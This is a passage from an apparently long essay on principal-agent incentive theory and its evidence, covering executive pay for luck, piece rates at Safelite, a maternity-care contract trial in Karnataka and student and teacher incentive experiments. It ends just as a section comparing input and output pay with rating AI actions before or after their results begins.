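In all these models, seeing the agent's action doesn't harm the principal, because she can ignore it. Andrea Prat's *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005) shows that it can harm her when the agent cares about his reputation. An agent who expects her to judge his ability from his actions may do what an able person would normally do, even when his private knowledge suggests a different action. Showing her the consequences of his actions doesn't have this effect.

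Suppose a client hires an investment adviser. The standard investment is the right one seven years in ten, and an unusual one is right in the other three. Half of all advisers are able and always know which is right. The others read the signs correctly 80% of the time. Even they should choose the unusual investment when the signs point to it, because they will then be right about 63% of the time. If all advisers act on what they know, they make the right choice 90% of the time on average.

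If the client sees only which investment the adviser chose, the unusual choice is a sign that he may be less able. Able advisers choose it 30% of the time and the others 38%, because the others sometimes choose it by mistake. The chance that an adviser is able is therefore about 44% if he made the unusual choice and 53% if he made the standard one. An adviser who cares what the client thinks has a reason to make the standard choice whatever he knows. If all advisers do so, they are right only 70% of the time, and the client learns nothing about their ability.

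If the principal sees only whether the investment succeeded, the chance that the adviser is able is 56% after a success and zero after a failure. The adviser then wants to be right, so he uses what he knows.

The effect depends on the client having a firm idea of what an able adviser would usually do. If each investment were right half the time, able and less able advisers would be equally likely to choose either one, and seeing the choice would not change her opinion of them. The adviser must also care about his reputation, and the results must arrive in time for the client to judge him by them. If they take twenty years, hiding his choices leaves her with no evidence of his ability in the meantime. An adviser who takes commissions on bad investments would also benefit from secrecy. A client who suspects this may prefer to see his choices and accept some conformity, especially if she knows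 enough about investments to recognise a bad one.

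## Observation: how firms actually pay

The linear model predicts that pay depends less on results in riskier jobs, while Prendergast's model can predict the opposite. Economists have tested these predictions using data on executive pay, farm leases and franchise contracts, as well as surveys of firms.

### Risk and pay for results

Prendergast reviewed the studies available in 2002. He counted a link between risk and result pay only if it was statistically significant at the 5% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a link that strong less than one time in twenty.

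| Who gets the pay | Studies | More result pay where risk is higher | Less result pay where risk is higher | No significant link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | 11 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Sharecroppers | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Franchisees | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Most of the studies of executives compared the fraction of the firm an executive owned with the volatility of the firm's returns. The results could depend on the statistical method. One study found the predicted negative link in a simple comparison, but the link was no longer statistically significant when the researchers allowed for the firm's own choice of contract.

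The farming studies found that tenants keep a larger share of the harvest where yields or profits vary more. Three of the five franchising studies found that firms in riskier businesses rely more on franchisees and less on salaried managers. Prendergast also looked at other settings, including timber sales, natural gas contracts and gold mining, and found no clear pattern. If journals prefer results that agree with the theory, the full record is even less favourable to the linear model than the published one.

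A 1971 study by the economist C. H. Hanumantha Rao, which Prendergast describes, suggests a reason. Rao compared rice and tobacco farmers in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Tobacco was the riskier crop, yet tobacco farmers were more likely to pay a fixed rent and keep the whole harvest. Rao argued that this was because they had more decisions to make. When the price of tobacco rose, a farmer could plant more of it. Land that suits rice is typically unsuitable for other crops, and a 10% change in the relative price of rice changed the area planted with it by less than 1%. A landlord therefore gained little by giving a rice farmer a reason to respond to prices.

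Prendergast thinks executives don't show the same positive link because they have similar freedom to make decisions. If boards rarely overrule chief executives, then chief executives make the decisions even at firms in stable industries.

He, Li and colleagues (2013), in *Uncertainty, Risk, and Incentives*, offer another explanation of executive pay. They distinguish bad luck in one year's results from uncertainty about a firm's long-run profitability. Investors who don't know that profitability can learn more about it from the firm's results when the manager works hard, and they use what they learn to decide how much more to invest. This gives them an extra reason to pay for results.

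The data fit this idea. Executives' wealth depended more on firm value at younger firms, firms with fewer physical assets, and firms where analysts' earnings forecasts were less accurate. But these firms also tend to have more room to grow, and He and colleagues could control for growth only imperfectly. They also accept that executives with strong incentives may choose more uncertain projects, in which case the pay would cause the uncertainty.

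### Adding workers' freedom to the comparison

If Prendergast is right, a study that leaves out how much freedom workers have will mix the effect of that freedom on commissions with the effect of risk. Suppose a firm directs its salesmen closely in two calm markets, where the variance of sales is 1 and 2, and pays commissions of 10% and 5%. In two unsettled markets, where the variance is 4 and 8, it lets the salesmen decide what to do and pays 40% and 30%. Within each pair, the riskier market has the lower commission, as the linear model predicts. But a researcher who sees only the variances and the commissions will find that commissions are much higher in the two riskiest markets.

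*Performance pay, delegation and multitasking under uncertainty and innovativeness* (Foss and Laursen, 2005) analyzes a 1996 survey of 993 Danish firms with more than 30 employees. The firms reported what share of their workforce received performance pay other than piece rates, and what share had responsibility delegated to them. About half used no such performance pay, while only a tenth delegated no responsibility.

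Foss and Laursen measured uncertainty by the variance of profits in the firm's industry, whether the firm reported increased competition, and whether it had recently launched a new product. Firms used more performance pay if their industry's profits varied more or if they had launched a new product, but increased competition made no difference. Firms that had launched a product new to the world were 19 percentage points more likely to use performance pay than otherwise similar firms that had launched nothing new. For a product new only to the firm, the difference was 8 points. The link with the variance of profits was strongest in industries that depend on specialised knowledge, such as chemicals and business services, and was not significant in industries such as construction and retailing.

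Their abstract describes the relation between performance pay and uncertainty as weak. That is accurate of the negative link that the linear model predicts, but their estimates mostly show a positive link.

Firms that delegated more also used more performance pay, as Prendergast expects. But Foss and Laursen found that uncertainty still mattered among firms that delegated equally, which Prendergast does not expect. The gap for products new to the world fell only from 19 points to 18. In a second analysis, which recorded only whether a firm used each practice at all, the variance of profits no longer had a significant effect on performance pay. Foss and Laursen acknowledge that this change came partly from discarding the information on how many workers were involved.

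Another limitation of the survey, which matters for both theories, is that it shows how many workers get performance pay but not how much of their pay depends on performance. A firm that gives everyone a 1% bonus scores higher than one that pays large commissions to a tenth of its staff, whereas the linear model is about the size of the commission.

DeVaro and Kurtulus (2011), in *An Empirical Analysis of Risk, Incentives and The Delegation of Worker Authority*, ran a similar test on a 1998 survey of British workplaces and got results closer to the theory. Riskier workplaces gave workers more authority, and workers with more authority got more incentive pay. Unlike the Danish firms, riskier British workplaces also used less incentive pay. The link between higher risk and less incentive pay was stronger when DeVaro and Kurtulus compared workplaces that gave workers similar authority, as it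 is within each pair of markets in the example.

The two surveys reach different conclusions about the direct effect of risk, but both find that workers' freedom and pay for results go together. *The Economics of Wild Goose Chases* lists seven studies from the United States, Italy, Denmark and Britain. In all seven, workers had less performance pay where their supervisors had more authority. The workers included bank branch managers, factory workers and sales staff.

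The pattern may not hold in every kind of job. In *The Relationship Between Delegation and Incentives Across Occupations* (2015), more delegation went with stronger incentives in simpler non-managerial jobs, but with weaker incentives in complex professional, technical and scientific jobs. This is evidence against Prendergast's prediction that complexity favours paying for results.

The paper's explanation is that strong incentives push workers towards safe tasks with low returns. Suppose a researcher can choose a safe project worth 9 or a risky one worth 10 on average, with a variance of 2. In the linear model, with a risk aversion of 2, if he gets 10% of the result, the risky project pays him 0.10 more on average and adds a risk cost of only 0.02, so he chooses it. If he gets 60%, the gain is 0.60 but the risk cost is 0.72, so he chooses the safe project. His employer, who wants him to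 choose the risky project, does better with the smaller share.

Foss and Laursen also tested multitask theory's prediction that employers will restrict what workers may do when their main work is hard to measure. They found that firms with new products were, if anything, more likely to use planned job rotation and quality circles, where workers meet to solve production problems. This seems a weak test, because an employer who plans the rotation still decides what each worker does.

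### Chief executives and luck

The informativeness principle makes a sharper prediction than the linear model does about how pay should treat luck that everyone can see. An oil company's board can look up the price of oil, so it should estimate how much the price added to profits and exclude that amount from the profits it uses to set its chief executive's pay.

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001), in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, tested whether boards remove luck from CEO pay at the 51 largest American oil companies between 1977 and 1994. Oil prices moved a great deal in those years for reasons outside any American executive's control. At the end of 1985, for example, they fell sharply because Saudi Arabia decided to produce more. Bertrand and Mullainathan first used the oil price to predict each company's performance, then measured how much pay rose or fell with the predicted part. If boards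 removed luck completely, pay would not respond to that part.

"Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?" found that pay responded to luck about as much as to performance in general. When shareholders' wealth rose by 1%, CEO pay rose by about 0.38%, and when it rose by 1% because of the oil price, pay rose by about 0.35%. When the accounting return rose by one percentage point, pay rose by 0.8% in general and by 2.15% if the cause was luck, though the second estimate is too imprecise to show that luck counted for more. Oil prices and average pay moved in the same direction in 12 of 17 years, and in the other five the price fell while pay rose.

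Bertrand and Mullainathan then studied 792 large American corporations between 1984 and 1991, using exchange rates and the average performance of the firm's industry as measures of luck, and found similar results. An extra 1,000 dollars of profit raised salary and bonus by about 17 cents in general and by about 35 cents if exchange rates had caused it, again with a wide margin of error. Stock options, which companies rarely adjust for the market, cannot explain this result, because it concerns salaries and bonuses, which boards set afresh and could have adjusted to remove luck.

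The pattern has lasted in the oil industry. A later study, summarised in *As Luck Would Have It* on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, found that a 10% rise in oil prices raises executives' pay at energy companies by 2%. Pay was nearly as sensitive to the oil price as to other changes in the company's market value.

### Weak boards or sensible contracts

Bertrand and Mullainathan's explanation, which they call skimming, is that many chief executives in effect set their own pay, limited by the fear that shareholders will notice and object. Shareholders are less likely to object in a good year, whatever made it good, so pay rises with luck.

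If Bertrand and Mullainathan are right, pay should depend less on luck where someone is watching the chief executive. They counted the shareholders on each board who owned at least 5% of the company. At firms with none, pay rose by about 4.5% for each percentage point that industry luck added to the accounting return. At firms with one, it rose by about 3.0%. The response of pay to performance in general hardly changed, so these firms did not simply have weaker incentives. When they measured performance by shareholders' wealth, pay for luck fell by 23% for each large shareholder on the board, but this estimate was not statistically significant.

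Pay for luck also rose with the chief executive's time in office, but only at firms with no large shareholder on the board. At those firms, a chief executive with nine years in the job had about 35% more pay for luck than a new one, when performance is measured by accounting returns. This fits the idea that chief executives gradually fill the board with friends unless a large owner stops them.

Other economists have treated pay for luck as efficient. One argument is that when the oil price rises, experienced oil executives become more valuable to rival companies, so a company has to pay more to keep its own. The participation constraint, and therefore pay, should change with the oil price. Bertrand and Mullainathan reply that chief executives did not change jobs more often in good times, and that industries with the most turnover did not have the most pay for luck. They concede that the threat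 of leaving might raise pay even if few people leave. The results on large shareholders are harder to explain this way, since a company with a watchful owner would also have to match outside offers.

A second argument, similar to Holmström's warning about distorting an oil company's investments, is that pay should give executives a reason to predict the oil price and react to it. But a board can give them that reason and still remove most of the luck. If it subtracts only what an average oil company gained from the price, an executive who reacted better than his rivals still earns more. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that pay rose at the average company, where there was no exceptional foresight to reward.

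Companies may also find it too hard to work out how much of their profit comes from luck. The oil price is public, but its effect on one company's profits is not. This difficulty probably explains some pay for luck, but it does not explain why companies with a large shareholder on the board would find the calculation easier.

Bertrand and Mullainathan conclude only that skimming explains at least some of the pay for luck at badly governed firms. They warn that firms with a large shareholder on the board may differ in other ways, so adding one would not necessarily reduce pay for luck. By the accounting measure, even firms with a large shareholder on the board paid more for luck than for performance in general.

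### A windshield company changes its pay

Lazear (2000), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, followed one firm as its pay changed, rather than comparing firms that pay in different ways. The Safelite Glass Corporation, which installs car windshields, moved from hourly wages to piece rates in the mid-1990s. Output per worker rose by 44%, and profits rose as well.

Part of a gain like this can come from a change in who does the work. Suppose half of a firm's installers fit two windshields a day and the other half fit four, so the average is three. Under piece rates everyone works 20% faster, and the average rises to 3.6. If workers as fast as the other half then replace the slow ones, it rises to 4.8. Output per worker has risen 60%, but no individual has sped up by more than 20%. To separate the two effects, a researcher has to compare the same people before and after the change.

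Lazear had data on about 3,000 workers over 19 months, according to ShareWillow's *Safelite Auto Glass Increased Employee Output by 44% with Profit Sharing*. About half of the gain in output came from the average worker producing more. Much of the rest came from a shift toward more productive workers, as theory predicts. An employer whose rivals already pay piece rates should expect a smaller gain, because the fastest workers may already have jobs they like.

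A before-and-after comparison can also mistake the effect of other changes, such as a busy season, for the effect of pay. In an earlier version of the paper, Lazear (1996) estimated the gain at between 20% and 36%, depending on what he held constant. He also found that workers received about half of the increase in their own productivity as higher pay. An installer who produced 20% more would then earn about 10% more, and the labour cost of each windshield would fall by about 8%, so both the workers and the firm could gain.

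Piece rates suit windshield installation because windshields are easy to count and the installer does most of the work alone. The result applies much less to the surgeon or the teacher in the earlier sections.

### When supervision gets cheaper

How hard it is to observe work should also affect how firms pay. Prendergast lists eight studies of franchising that measured how hard it was for headquarters to supervise an outlet. The studies judged this by the outlet's distance from headquarters, whether it was in a thinly populated area, or whether the company had other outlets nearby. All eight found more franchising where supervision was harder.

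Software that records a driver's route or an office worker's activity makes supervision cheaper at any distance, so by the same reasoning it should move pay towards inputs. In Prendergast's two-task model, if measuring results cost 2 more than measuring effort, result pay was worthwhile when the variance of the tasks' values was above 12.6. If software makes effort cheaper to measure and the difference rises to 3, the variance has to be above about 28. But the same software can also count deliveries or sales, which makes results cheaper to measure too, so the effect depends on which cost falls more.

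Monitoring software also does little for an employer who doesn't know what her staff should be doing, so theory predicts that cheaper monitoring will change pay most in routine jobs. The franchising studies cannot confirm this, because they compare outlets in different places. Headquarters may find an outlet in a remote town harder to inspect and may also know less about its customers, and either would be a reason to franchise.

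### Why firms' choices are hard to interpret

Researchers can compare only the contracts that firms and workers chose, and they rarely see the reasons for the choice. One possible reason is that people who mind risk less choose riskier work, as with the salesmen in the linear model. Prendergast cites a study of tenant farmers by Daniel Ackerberg and Maristella Botticini that accounted for this matching. It found that richer farmers, who can bear more risk, were more likely to rent for a fixed fee, as the standard theory predicts.

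Most tests of the theory also assume that firms choose well, so that the contracts they use are the ones that work best. Foss and Laursen point out that some firms may be badly organised and that competition may not have driven them out yet. They suggest checking whether firms that follow the theory do better over time. At Safelite, Lazear concluded from the rise in profits that the company's hourly wages had been a mistake. A researcher who had surveyed the company a few years earlier might have taken those wages as evidence that hourly pay suits windshield installation.

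Firms that switch to piece rates, as Safelite did, probably gain more than other firms would, because firms that expect a large gain are the most likely to switch.

Even studying the same workers under both kinds of pay may not solve the problem. *Piece Rates, Fixed Wages, and Incentive Effects* uses nearly six months of payroll records from a tree-planting firm in British Columbia that paid piece rates at some times and fixed wages at others. Comparing each planter with himself removes differences in skill. But the firm decided when to use each kind of pay, and it may have paid fixed wages on steep or rocky ground, where anyone would plant fewer trees. The paper must therefore model the firm's choice of pay as well as the planters' effort, and its estimate of the effect of piece rates depends on that model being right.

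## Experiments: effort pay and result pay compared

Safelite's managers chose when to switch to piece rates, and Rao's tobacco farmers agreed to their own leases. In a randomized trial, researchers assign contracts at random, so the groups differ only by chance at the start. If their results later differ by more than chance would explain, the pay caused the difference. Trials that compare input pay directly with output pay are rare, partly because researchers have to measure both the work and its results, which few employers can do.

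### Maternity care in Karnataka

Mohanan and colleagues ran such a trial between 2012 and 2014 among private maternity providers, most of them doctors with small clinics, in rural parts of Karnataka, India. More than 90% of births there took place in medical facilities, but maternal mortality was still high. *Designing Contracts for Healthcare Providers in India*, a summary of the trial by the research network J-PAL, reports 144 maternal deaths per 100,000 live births, compared with 66 in neighbouring Kerala.

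The researchers recruited 140 providers, of whom five later dropped out. That left 38 with a contract that paid for inputs, 53 with one that paid for outputs, and 44 in a control group with no incentive pay. Every provider received the same official guidelines on maternity care and a small fee for taking part.

The input contract paid providers for following the guidelines in five areas, from check-ups during pregnancy to advice on looking after a newborn. In childbirth care, for example, the researchers estimated that patients were getting about 65% of the recommended care and paid 750 rupees for each percentage point above that. The output contract paid for low rates of three complications: post-partum haemorrhage (heavy bleeding after birth), sepsis, and pre-eclampsia (a pregnancy disorder involving high blood pressure). A provider earned 850 rupees for each percentage point the haemorrhage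 rate fell below 35%, and another 15,000 rupees if no newborn died.

Neither contract could cost a provider money. Each could pay up to about 150,000 rupees (2,700 dollars), a little over 15% of a specialist doctor's salary.

The researchers interviewed 2,895 mothers, usually one to three weeks after the birth, about their symptoms and the care they had received. The researchers did not rely on the providers' reports because providers had a reason to exaggerate and, according to earlier research, tend to underestimate blood loss by about a third. To find questions that mothers could answer accurately, they had nurses observe 150 deliveries and compared the nurses' notes with what the mothers remembered.

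In the control group, 36.5% of mothers had a haemorrhage. The rate was 8.4 percentage points lower under the input contract and 7.4 points lower under the output contract, so each reduced haemorrhages by roughly a fifth. Each estimate has a margin of error of almost six points. The trial is good evidence that both contracts worked, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a noticeable difference between them.

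Neither contract clearly changed the other three outcomes. Providers can do little to prevent pre-eclampsia, and 99% of control-group providers already wore gloves during deliveries, an important protection against sepsis.

### How the clinics changed

Providers who could earn incentive pay were about 7 percentage points more likely than the control group to stock injectable drugs that reduce bleeding, though 93% of the control group also had them. Under the output contract, the rate at which providers had to remove the placenta by hand fell by 7 points, from 29%, which suggests that fewer births had gone wrong. The rate fell by 5 points under the input contract, but that estimate could be due to chance.

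The input contract's success is harder to explain, because the contract did not measurably raise providers' overall scores in any of the five areas it paid for. Mohanan and colleagues point out that each score combines many steps, only a few of which affect bleeding. They also cite a trial in rural India where staff coached to follow a childbirth checklist completed more of its steps, but the mothers' and babies' health did not significantly improve.

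The input contract may also have encouraged a step that was going out of date. Mothers under it were about 7 percentage points more likely to report having their abdomen massaged after the birth, although this estimate is only marginally significant. The contract used 2009 guidelines, and by 2012 the World Health Organization no longer recommended the massage as standard practice. An employer who pays for steps has to keep the list current, a task that can be left to the staff when they are paid for results.

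The contracts stated that they would be void if a provider turned risky patients away, as Prendergast's surgeon might. To check, the researchers surveyed about 75 households around each clinic and found no sign that providers had done so. Based on the mothers' characteristics, 46% of the control group were expected to have at least one of the four bad outcomes, compared with 52% under the input contract and 55% under the output contract. The researchers think better care may have attracted women at higher risk. If so, the trial understates how much the care improved.

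### Why the output contract cost four times as much

The average provider earned 13,850 rupees under the input contract and 56,812 under the output contract, about four times as much. Haemorrhages fell by a comparable amount under both contracts (Mohanan et al., 2021).

The 2019 working paper suggests that some of the gap may be a risk premium. This seems doubtful, because the providers did not bargain over their pay. The researchers set the rates to fit a budget before they knew how anyone would respond.

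The output contract also paid providers for luck. About 1.2% of newborns in the control group died, and the researchers surveyed about 21 mothers per provider. A provider with the same death rate had about a three in four chance of collecting the 15,000 rupees for no deaths, so the bonus was worth about 11,500 rupees on average. The haemorrhage payment also rewarded luck. Because 21 patients is a small sample, a provider whose true rate stayed at 35% would record a lower one about half the time. Providers lost no money when their recorded rate was higher, so luck alone would earn that provider about 3,500 rupees on average. These two amounts add up to more than the average total payment under the input contract. This is the limited liability problem from the section on the cost of paying for results.

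Mohanan and colleagues warn that the trial can't rank the two kinds of contract by efficiency because it tested only one set of rates for each. They call the nearly equal results a convenient accident. If providers would have responded as strongly to much lower rates for outputs, the output contract could have achieved the same result for less. They add that the amount paid for results mattered in other trials that varied it. J-PAL's conclusion that paying for inputs was more cost-effective holds for these two contracts but is not a general result.

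### Trained and less trained providers

Most models in the section on specific knowledge assume that the agent knows more than the principal. Mohanan and colleagues consider agents who may know less. Suppose that an hour of preparing drugs prevents two haemorrhages and an hour of massage prevents one, but a poorly trained provider believes the opposite. If his pay depends on results, he will spend his time on massage. If it depends on inputs, and the person who wrote the contract knows the research, the provider will prepare the drugs whatever he believes. The model therefore predicts that training matters under output pay but not under input pay.

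About 60% of the providers had advanced training in obstetrics or a related field. The next table shows the working paper's estimates of how much each contract changed the haemorrhage rate for each group.

| Provider's training | Input contract | Output contract |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | −5.2 points | −0.7 points |
| Advanced | −10.6 points | −10.1 points |

Under the output contract, haemorrhage rates fell about 9 percentage points more among patients of providers with advanced training than among patients of those with basic training (J-PAL gives 11). The difference was just short of significance at the 5% level. Adjusting for the better equipment in the more highly trained providers' clinics left the gap the same size but widened its margin of error, so it could easily have been due to chance. The abstract of the 2019 working paper said providers with advanced training performed better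 under output incentives, while the 2021 abstract says they "may have performed better".

The table also shows that providers with advanced training did as well under the input contract as under the output contract. The contracts differed mainly for providers with basic training, who barely improved when the researchers paid them for results, and even this difference is small compared with the margins of error. The trial offers some support for the claim that result pay does little for people who don't know how to get the result. It doesn't show that skilled people need result pay to do their best work.

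Evidence that result pay encouraged providers to experiment is slightly better. Among providers with advanced training, the output contract raised the share who said they had tried new strategies by 36 percentage points. The 14-point increase under the input contract could be due to chance. Both figures rely on self-reports, and the new strategies were not necessarily good.

Providers who had been most doubtful that doctors could prevent haemorrhages improved by about 13 points under either contract, while the most confident improved by much less. The researchers suggest that the confident providers were already working hard. J-PAL reports that the output contract reduced haemorrhages by 13.3 points among less conscientious providers and had no effect among the more conscientious. Risk-averse providers responded much like the others. This is consistent with the linear model, in which risk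 aversion does not change how hard an agent works under a given contract.

### Neglected newborns

Besides its expense, the output contract had one clear drawback, which was that mothers whose providers were on it received less advice about caring for their newborns. This was an unusual multitask problem because the contract included a bonus for keeping newborns alive.

Before the trial, 35% of the providers rated newborn deaths as the hardest of the four outcomes to improve, and they generally blamed these deaths on what families did at home. When asked which outcome was most important to improve, 75% chose haemorrhage and 9% chose newborn deaths. The bonus did not encourage them to give advice they thought would make no difference.

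There was no such fall under the input contract, which paid for the advice itself. Paying for every result that matters is therefore not enough to prevent neglect. The agent must also believe that his work affects each result, and he may be wrong about that.

### Paying American pupils

Pupils may know even less than a poorly trained doctor about how to get a good result. The economist Roland Fryer tested this by paying pupils in randomly chosen schools in several American cities. The table shows the effects on test scores in standard deviations. A gain of 0.15 would move an average pupil ahead of about 6% of the others.

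| City and grade | What earned money | Effect on reading | Effect on maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas, 2nd | Reading a book and passing a quiz on it ($2) | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| New York, 7th | Scores on ten tests | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| Chicago, 9th | Grades in five subjects | None found | None found |
| Washington, 6th–8th | Attendance, behaviour, short tests and two measures chosen by each school | 0.15 | 0.14 |
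| Houston, 5th | Mastering a maths objective ($2) | −0.04 | 0.08 |

In the 2010 working paper *Financial Incentives and Student Achievement*, Fryer concluded that paying pupils for inputs raised their achievement and paying them for outputs did not. He suggests in the abstract that pupils don't know how to turn their excitement about the money into better scores, though he adds that a lack of self-control or unpredictable test results could also explain the pattern.

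Fryer was more cautious in the published article, *Financial Incentives and Student Achievement* (2011), which covers trials in Dallas, New York and Chicago. About 27,000 pupils in 203 schools took part, roughly half of them in schools that paid. He found no statistically significant overall effect on state test scores in any of the three cities, even in Dallas, where pupils earned money for an input. The only significant effect was among English-speaking pupils in Dallas, whose reading improved by 0.17. The reading of pupils in bilingual classes got worse, though this could be chance. Fryer designed the trials to detect effects of 0.15 or more, so he may have missed smaller effects that were still worth the modest cost.

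Paying for test scores in New York did not raise scores, even on the tests that determined the payments. In Chicago, grades rose slightly, but test scores did not.

The Washington experiment gives the strongest support for input pay. Fryer, Devi and Holden (2016), in *Vertical versus Horizontal Incentives in Education*, found that pupils in the schools that paid them committed 28% fewer behavioural offences and were 13.5% more likely to say that they had done most or all of their homework. The gains in reading and maths gave the programme an estimated annual return of 32%, the third-highest of the 16 education experiments they compared. But only 17 schools paid their pupils. When the researchers allowed for the similarity of pupils within a school, the first-year gains remained significant, but the gains for the second year and for the two years combined narrowly missed significance.

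In each city, the researchers compared one way of paying pupils with not paying them, so the experiments are not a randomized comparison of input pay with output pay. The cities also differed in the pupils' ages and the size of the payments, as well as in what earned the money. Fryer and colleagues explain that they could not test several schemes in one city because of the press attention, and that each local government wanted its own version. The division between input and output pay is also imprecise, since Washington's list included short tests and pupils in Houston had to pass a test to show that they had mastered an objective.

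### One subject at the expense of others

Houston paid pupils and their parents for maths objectives only, and teachers could earn bonuses for test scores. The pupils mastered 1.09 standard deviations more objectives than the control group, but their scores on the state maths test rose by only 0.08 standard deviations. Their science and social studies scores fell, and their reading scores may have fallen too.

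Strong and weak pupils both mastered more objectives, so a school that looked only at that number would have thought the scheme was helping both groups. Pupils who had started with high maths scores improved in maths and did no worse in reading. Weaker pupils did not improve in maths, and their scores in the other subjects fell by 0.11. Two years after the payments stopped, the stronger pupils were still ahead in maths by 0.33, while the weaker ones were behind in reading by 0.13. Fryer and colleagues interpret this as pupils moving effort from one subject to another.

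In Washington, where pupils could earn money in several ways, the researchers found no such loss. This fits the multitask theory, since pupils have less unpaid work to neglect when the pay covers more of what they do. Differences between the two cities could also explain the result.

### Paying teachers

*Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2012) tested paying teachers for attendance, the simplest input to pay for, in single-teacher village schools in Rajasthan. The researchers gave teachers in randomly chosen schools a camera with a tamper-proof date and time. A pupil photographed the teacher with the class at the start and end of each day, and the teacher's salary depended on the number of days with valid photographs.

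Teacher absence halved, falling by 21 percentage points, and pupils' test scores rose by 0.17 standard deviations. When they were at school, teachers with cameras spent as large a share of their time teaching as those in the control group, so the pay increased teaching as well as attendance.

This is close to a forcing contract. The photographs measured attendance almost perfectly, and no one needed expert knowledge to see that a teacher should be at school. The contract also worked because teacher attendance was what the schools lacked. If the teachers had already been coming every day but teaching badly, it would have achieved nothing.

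In *Teacher Incentives*, Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied a programme in Kenya that rewarded primary school teachers for their pupils' scores on district exams and penalised them for pupils who missed the exams. More pupils took the exams and scores on them rose, but pupils did no better on other tests that did not affect the prizes. Teachers held more sessions to prepare pupils for the exams, though they did not come to school more often or set more homework.

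The programme would have looked like a success by the reward formula alone. The researchers found the problem only because they had also given pupils a test that carried no rewards.

In the Kenyan trial, paying teachers for test scores produced test preparation instead of learning, but this doesn't always happen. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) found that Indian pupils whose teachers earned bonuses for test scores also did better in subjects that carried no bonus.

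### Speed and quality in Chinese factories

For *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2018), Hong, Hossain and colleagues offered factory workers in China a bonus for each unit they produced above a target, and separately measured the quality of their work. They made more than 2,200 observations of 126 workers, some of whom normally earned a flat wage and others a piece rate.

The workers on a flat wage produced much more when they could earn the bonus, but the quality of their work fell sharply. Those on a piece rate produced only slightly more, and their quality did not change. The theory predicts this, because the bonus gives workers on a flat wage a new reason to put speed ahead of care, while workers on a piece rate already have a reason to hurry. Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder responds the same way when the homeowner first offers him a bonus for speed.

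An employer who tested the bonus only on her piece-rate workers would conclude that it was harmless. If she then offered it to the rest of her staff, she would get a lot of bad work.

### When the judge knows the result

In these trials, a formula fixed in advance determined most of the pay. Many employers instead rely on the judgement of someone who usually knows how the work turned out. Laboratory experiments can show how this knowledge affects the judgement, because the experimenter controls what the evaluator sees.

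In Brownback and Kuhn's *Understanding Outcome Bias* (2019), principals judged agents whose effort they could see exactly but whose outcomes also depended on luck. By the informativeness principle, the principals should have ignored the outcome, since it gave them no further information about effort. But they showed what psychologists call outcome bias, treating lucky agents better than unlucky ones who had made the same effort.

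The bias is unfair and also weakens incentives. In the project where working costs the agent 10 and raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8, suppose a supervisor can see whether he works, and promises him 20 if he does and nothing if he idles. If she unintentionally lets the result decide half the payment, he can expect 18 if he works and 4 if he idles, so working raises his pay by 14 instead of 20. If the result decides the whole payment, he can expect 16 if he works and 8 if he idles. The difference of 8 is less than his effort costs him, so he idles.

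Brownback and Kuhn also tested two possible remedies. The first remedy let principals choose whether to learn about the agent's luck, and they did not avoid the information, although it biased them. When agents controlled the information instead, they used it strategically to reduce their punishments. The second had a third party with nothing at stake judge the agent. Third parties were as biased as principals, so disappointment at losing money cannot be the whole explanation for the bias. Both groups tended to believe that lucky agents had worked harder than unlucky agents who had made identical choices.

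In *Why Blame?*, Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini (2013) had an agent choose either a lottery or a safe payment on behalf of a principal. The principal received the proceeds, then divided a separate sum between the agent and a third person. Principals based the agent's share partly on how the lottery turned out, whichever option the agent had chosen. An agent who chose the safe payment could therefore receive less because the lottery he had turned down would have paid well.

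The researchers attribute this to a habit that makes sense in other settings. An investment adviser usually knows more than his client, so a bad result is evidence that he chose badly, and a client who never blamed him would get careless advice. In the experiment, the agents knew no more about the lottery than the principals did, but the principals still behaved as if the agents knew more.

The more a judge already knows about whether an agent worked, the less the result should change her mind. Suppose she thinks he is equally likely to have worked or idled. If the project fails, her estimate that he worked should fall from 50% to 25%, and if it succeeds, her estimate should rise to 67%. But if she has watched him closely and is 99% sure that he worked, a failed project should lower her estimate only to 97%. If she is certain, the result should make no difference. A judge shows outcome bias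 when she doesn't give the result less weight as her other evidence improves.

A judge with good evidence about the work should therefore record her opinion of it before she learns the result. The experiments suggest that it is not enough to tell her to ignore the result, to let her decide whether to look at it, or to bring in a neutral person who has seen it. If her evidence is poor, or the agent knows something she doesn't, hiding the result would throw away useful information. In that case, she could judge the work once without the result and again with it, so that reviewers can see how much it changed her mind.

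Laboratory stakes are small, and a principal who will never meet the agent again may be less careful than a real employer. But outcome bias could be one reason for Bertrand and Mullainathan's finding that chief executives get paid for luck. A board with no wish to please the chief executive might still overestimate his contribution in a year when the oil price rose. Outcome bias can't be the only reason, since it doesn't explain why boards with a large shareholder paid less for luck.

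### Which predictions held

The multitask prediction has the best support. Workers in the Chinese factories and pupils in Houston neglected unpaid work, and the Kenyan teachers raised only the scores that earned prizes. The Karnataka trial shows that agents can also neglect work that affects their pay if they don't believe they can change the result. The prediction does not imply that every incentive causes harm. Paying teachers for attendance in Rajasthan did not reduce their teaching, and paying Indian teachers for test scores seems to have helped in other subjects too.

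The trials, especially in Rajasthan, also support the idea that an employer should pay for an input when she can verify it and knows it is the right one. Input pay worked in Karnataka too, at a quarter of the cost of output pay. The cost of output pay there is consistent with the theory's prediction that paying for results is expensive when agents cannot lose money. But none of these trials varied the amount of luck in the results while keeping everything else the same, so they do not test the linear model's prediction that noisier results call for weaker incentives.

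The evidence on specific knowledge is weaker. Providers with advanced training did no better under output pay than under input pay in Karnataka, though more of them said they had tried something new. Prendergast's prediction concerns cases where the principal doesn't know what the agent should do, and in Karnataka the guidelines already covered the main ways of preventing haemorrhage. A fairer test would randomize contracts in work where no such guidelines exist.

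The informativeness principle implies that principals who see an agent's effort exactly should ignore his luck when setting his pay, but principals in the experiments took luck into account.

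## Argument by analogy: approving AI actions before or after the results are known

Rating an AI system's action before its results are known is like paying a worker for inputs, and rating it afterwards is like paying for outputs. The analogy is only partial, but it helps explain what can go wrong with each kind of rating.

### Approval-directed agents

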